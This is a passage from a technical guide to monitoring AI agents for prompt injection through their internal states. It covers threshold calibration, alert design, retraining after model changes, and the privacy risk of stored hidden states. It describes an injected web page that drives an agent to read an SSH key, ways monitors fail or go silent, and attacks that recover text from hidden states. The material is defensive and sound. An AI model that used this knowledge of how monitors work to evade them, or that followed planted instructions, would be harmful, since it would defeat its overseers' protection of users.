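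*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a silent run of a text-based monitor in a working agent system. On the first day, a rule against repetitive text raised a false alarm on a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared, and it would have done so every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. The silent run was clearly useful, but 26 days without an alarm do not show that the monitor would have caught an attack. A company should therefore also send test sessions with planted instructions through the system, using tools that can't do harm.

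The silent run also supplies the data for the threshold. Gao recommends counting false alarms per task because they add up over repeated checks. At the hypothetical company, a harmless session with ten risky calls would have a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. To set a threshold for whole sessions, the company takes the highest score from each harmless session and sorts these scores.

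If it uses the largest maximum as the threshold, the exact form of the earlier $3/n$ rule gives the number $m$ of independent sessions it needs to be 95% confident that at most a share $\alpha$ of harmless sessions will cause a false alarm:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

To limit false alarms to 5% of sessions, the company needs at least 59 harmless sessions for setting the threshold. A 1% limit needs at least 299, and a 0.5% limit needs at least 598. With more sessions, the company can choose a lower threshold and catch more attacks. In one of Gao's tests, 100 harmless cases were enough to set the threshold at the second-highest score for a 5% limit and at the fifth-highest for a 10% limit. Another test had only 23 harmless cases, too few for either limit, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms, which could be mistaken on a dashboard for a perfect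 false-alarm rate.

A busy company could collect 598 sessions in a day, but one day's sessions would not include the month-end accounts. Many might also be near copies of the same task, which would violate the formula's assumption that sessions are independent. The silent run should cover the company's normal cycle of work, and someone should read the highest-scoring sessions in case one contains a real attack.

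The threshold may still fail on later traffic. Gao's thresholds for a 10% false-alarm limit produced nearly twice that rate on the test data. For the activation monitor, Gao calculated a probability under 0.2% that a gap that large would arise by chance, so the test tasks evidently differed from those used to set the threshold. The overall rate can also be low when one department's rate is high. A text monitor in the same study had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the chat service Slack. Both figures come from only two false alarms, but the company should still check its own rates for each tool and team.

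### Log, ask or block

After the silent run, the company can turn on responses one class at a time. Blocking attempts to read keys is a good place to start, because agents rarely have a legitimate reason to read them, so a block will seldom interrupt work. Logging suits calls that are easy to undo. Red Hat also lists redacting, rewriting and rerouting among the actions a guardrail can take.

When the company asks a person, it has to choose between the user and a security analyst. The user knows what the request meant and can answer in seconds, but may approve everything out of habit. The analyst is slower but might notice that the same web page triggered alarms in several sessions. For a payment, the company could ask the user first and send the case to an analyst if the user rejects it.

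The question should name the action and its apparent source, for example: "The agent wants to read your private SSH key. The instruction seems to come from a web page. Did you ask for this?" The question must also show every argument in full, because the dialog in Invariant Labs' test of Cursor left out the stolen key. AttnLocate's alerts contain the suspicious passage, its source and the authority rule that the call broke, which is most of what a reviewer needs.

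A probe outputs only a score. Zenity Labs adds a second classifier based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into features that people can often interpret. For a made-up prompt asking for help with a bomb, the active features included one for role-play requests and one for questions about dangerous chemicals. An outside security company could use descriptions of these features to explain an alarm without seeing the conversation. But many features are active at once, and Zenity Labs acknowledges that some are hard to interpret or unrelated to the alarm.

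Blocking a tool call leaves the planted instruction in the context, so the agent may try again with another tool. If the monitor can locate the suspicious text, the client should remove it. Otherwise, the agent should start again from the user's request without the latest tool result. The client should end the session after a second blocked attempt.

### What to refit after a change

A monitor depends on details of the model and prompt that other teams may change without thinking of it.

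| Change | What can go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned model | The probe's weights or the chosen attention heads no longer fit | Collect new internal data, retrain and set a new threshold |
| Different numerical precision | Scores move up or down | Replay the test set and reset the threshold; retrain if attacks no longer rank highest |
| New system prompt or template | Positions shift, and different attacks succeed | Check the labels, collect new outcomes and retest |
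| New tool or tool description | No rule covers the call, and normal scores change | Add a rule and run that tool's check silently |
| New engine or plugin version | Values are missing or belong to another request | Compare scores on saved cases before switching |

Ko and colleagues describe vLLM Hook's configuration files as specific to a model and a task, so a new model needs a new file. AttnLocate did worse on models it was not trained on. No published study appears to measure how reduced precision or a new prompt template affects the accuracy of MindGuard, AttnLocate or the injection probes. Until one does, a company should retest its monitor after reducing precision or changing the prompt template.

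The simplest way to prepare for a new model version is to save a fixed test set of a few hundred harmless and attacked contexts as text. The company can run this set through each new version before releasing it to users. Saved hidden states would be useless for this, because the new model produces different ones.

Some drift happens without a release, as employees find new uses for the agent. The company can track the median score and the highest 1% of scores for each tool, and the share of planted tests that the monitor catches. A sudden jump in scores on the day of an update suggests a technical fault, while a slow rise suggests that the agent's work has changed. A fall may mean that the monitor has stopped working.

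An unusual number of alarms is also a rough warning sign. If the invented company normally gets ten false alarms a day, chance alone would produce 20 or more on about one day in 290, and two or fewer on about one day in 360. In practice, alarms tend to cluster, so such days will be somewhat more common, but still rare enough to justify looking for a cause.

### Stored hidden states can reveal the text

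The monitor's records need as much protection as the conversations themselves, because research from 2025 and 2026 shows that it is unsafe to assume nobody can turn hidden states back into words.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recover a text from a model's stored hidden states one token at a time. They feed the model an arbitrary vector in place of the first token and adjust it until the resulting hidden state matches the stored one. Then they test the real tokens closest to that vector, keep the best match and move on to the next position. With their most thorough settings, they recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token texts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2, a small older model, at 27.5 seconds a token. An earlier method, SIPIT, took 0.65 seconds a token and recovered all 100 of the texts used to compare the two methods. Słowikowski and Majewski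 conclude that these hidden states are as sensitive as the original text.

Longer texts and larger models are also vulnerable. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a token-level F1 score of 86.9 out of 100. A different group developed the exposure probe. The attack requires the model's weights, but this gives little protection to a company using an open-weight model, because a thief can download the same weights.

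A second attack works without the weights. The attacker collects hidden states for their own texts and trains another model to translate hidden states into text. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, this attack reached an F1 of 81.6. Dong and colleagues include among the attackers a safety auditor who has permission to read the hidden states and secretly keeps them. A monitoring vendor would have the same access.

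They also tested four defences: rounding the numbers, randomly dropping some of them, adding noise to the input, and adding noise calibrated for differential privacy, a formal limit on what data can reveal. None prevented recovery completely, and the second attack still worked unless the defence badly damaged the model's output. A monitor might tolerate more noise than the model can, since it only computes a score from its copy of the numbers, but this would need testing for each probe.

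Both studies used the hidden states of every token, whereas many probes store only the last token's. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds about 65,000 bits, or less than one bit per token for a context of 100,000 tokens. It can't contain the whole text, but it could reveal the subject or a name. Słowikowski and Majewski cite earlier work that recovered coherent sentences from a single vector, although those vectors came from models built to represent the meaning of short texts.

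The safest policy is to compute the score in memory and delete the hidden states immediately. vLLM Hook can pass captured values to its analyzer in memory or save them to disk, so the operator should check which option is enabled. The permanent record needs only the score, the threshold, the versions of the model and monitor, the source label, the call and the decision.

When a monitor raises an alarm, the company can keep the context as text in a restricted store for a limited time, and recompute the hidden states if an investigator needs them. This only works if the company also keeps the version of the model that was running at the time. Any hidden states it keeps, for example to train a probe, should have the same access rules and deletion date as the conversations they came from. If the company removes customers' names from its logs but keeps the hidden states of the original messages,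 somebody could recover the names from those hidden states. The company should treat stored attention queries and keys with the same caution.

### Build on open tools or buy

A company that already runs vLLM can start with vLLM Hook and its demonstration probe for tool calls. Zenity Labs has also released its code and datasets. The company still has to find the right layers or heads, collect its own examples and connect the score to the client. *AASE* (2026), which Google lists among its publications, proposes probes for blocking an agent's actions and enforcing company policy.

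Several vendors offer products for this monitoring, but there is little public evidence for them. *Glass-Box Security* (2026), a conference talk, presents a design called Starseer and argues that companies need to host their own models to see what happens inside them. *Realm Labs* (2026), a company profile that AI tools compiled without human checking, describes a product that reportedly inspects attention patterns and token probabilities. According to the profile, the company has not publicly documented how the product does this.

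Before buying a monitoring product, a company should ask whether it reads hidden states from the agent's own model or from a second model. A second model, as at Rakuten, can evaluate the text but can't show what the agent's model attended to when it made the call. The company should also ask whether hidden states leave its servers, who will retrain the monitor after the next model update, and how quickly. It should also run a silent trial on its own traffic.

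### What an enterprise has that a laboratory lacks

A laboratory can train its monitors on the attacks it sees across many customers, while a single company may not recognise one real injection in a year. The laboratory also employs the people who trained the model. An enterprise that downloads Qwen or Llama has to find out by experiment which layers and heads are useful, and again whenever it changes models. Because monitors transfer poorly between datasets, the enterprise also has to plant attacks in copies of its own emails, documents and tool results.

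However, the company already has the source labels and rules that a laboratory would have to get from its customers, and it can check with the employee who made the request. In the SSH case, if the monitor traces the path back to the web page, the company can refuse the call under its own rules, even if it has never seen the attacker's wording before.
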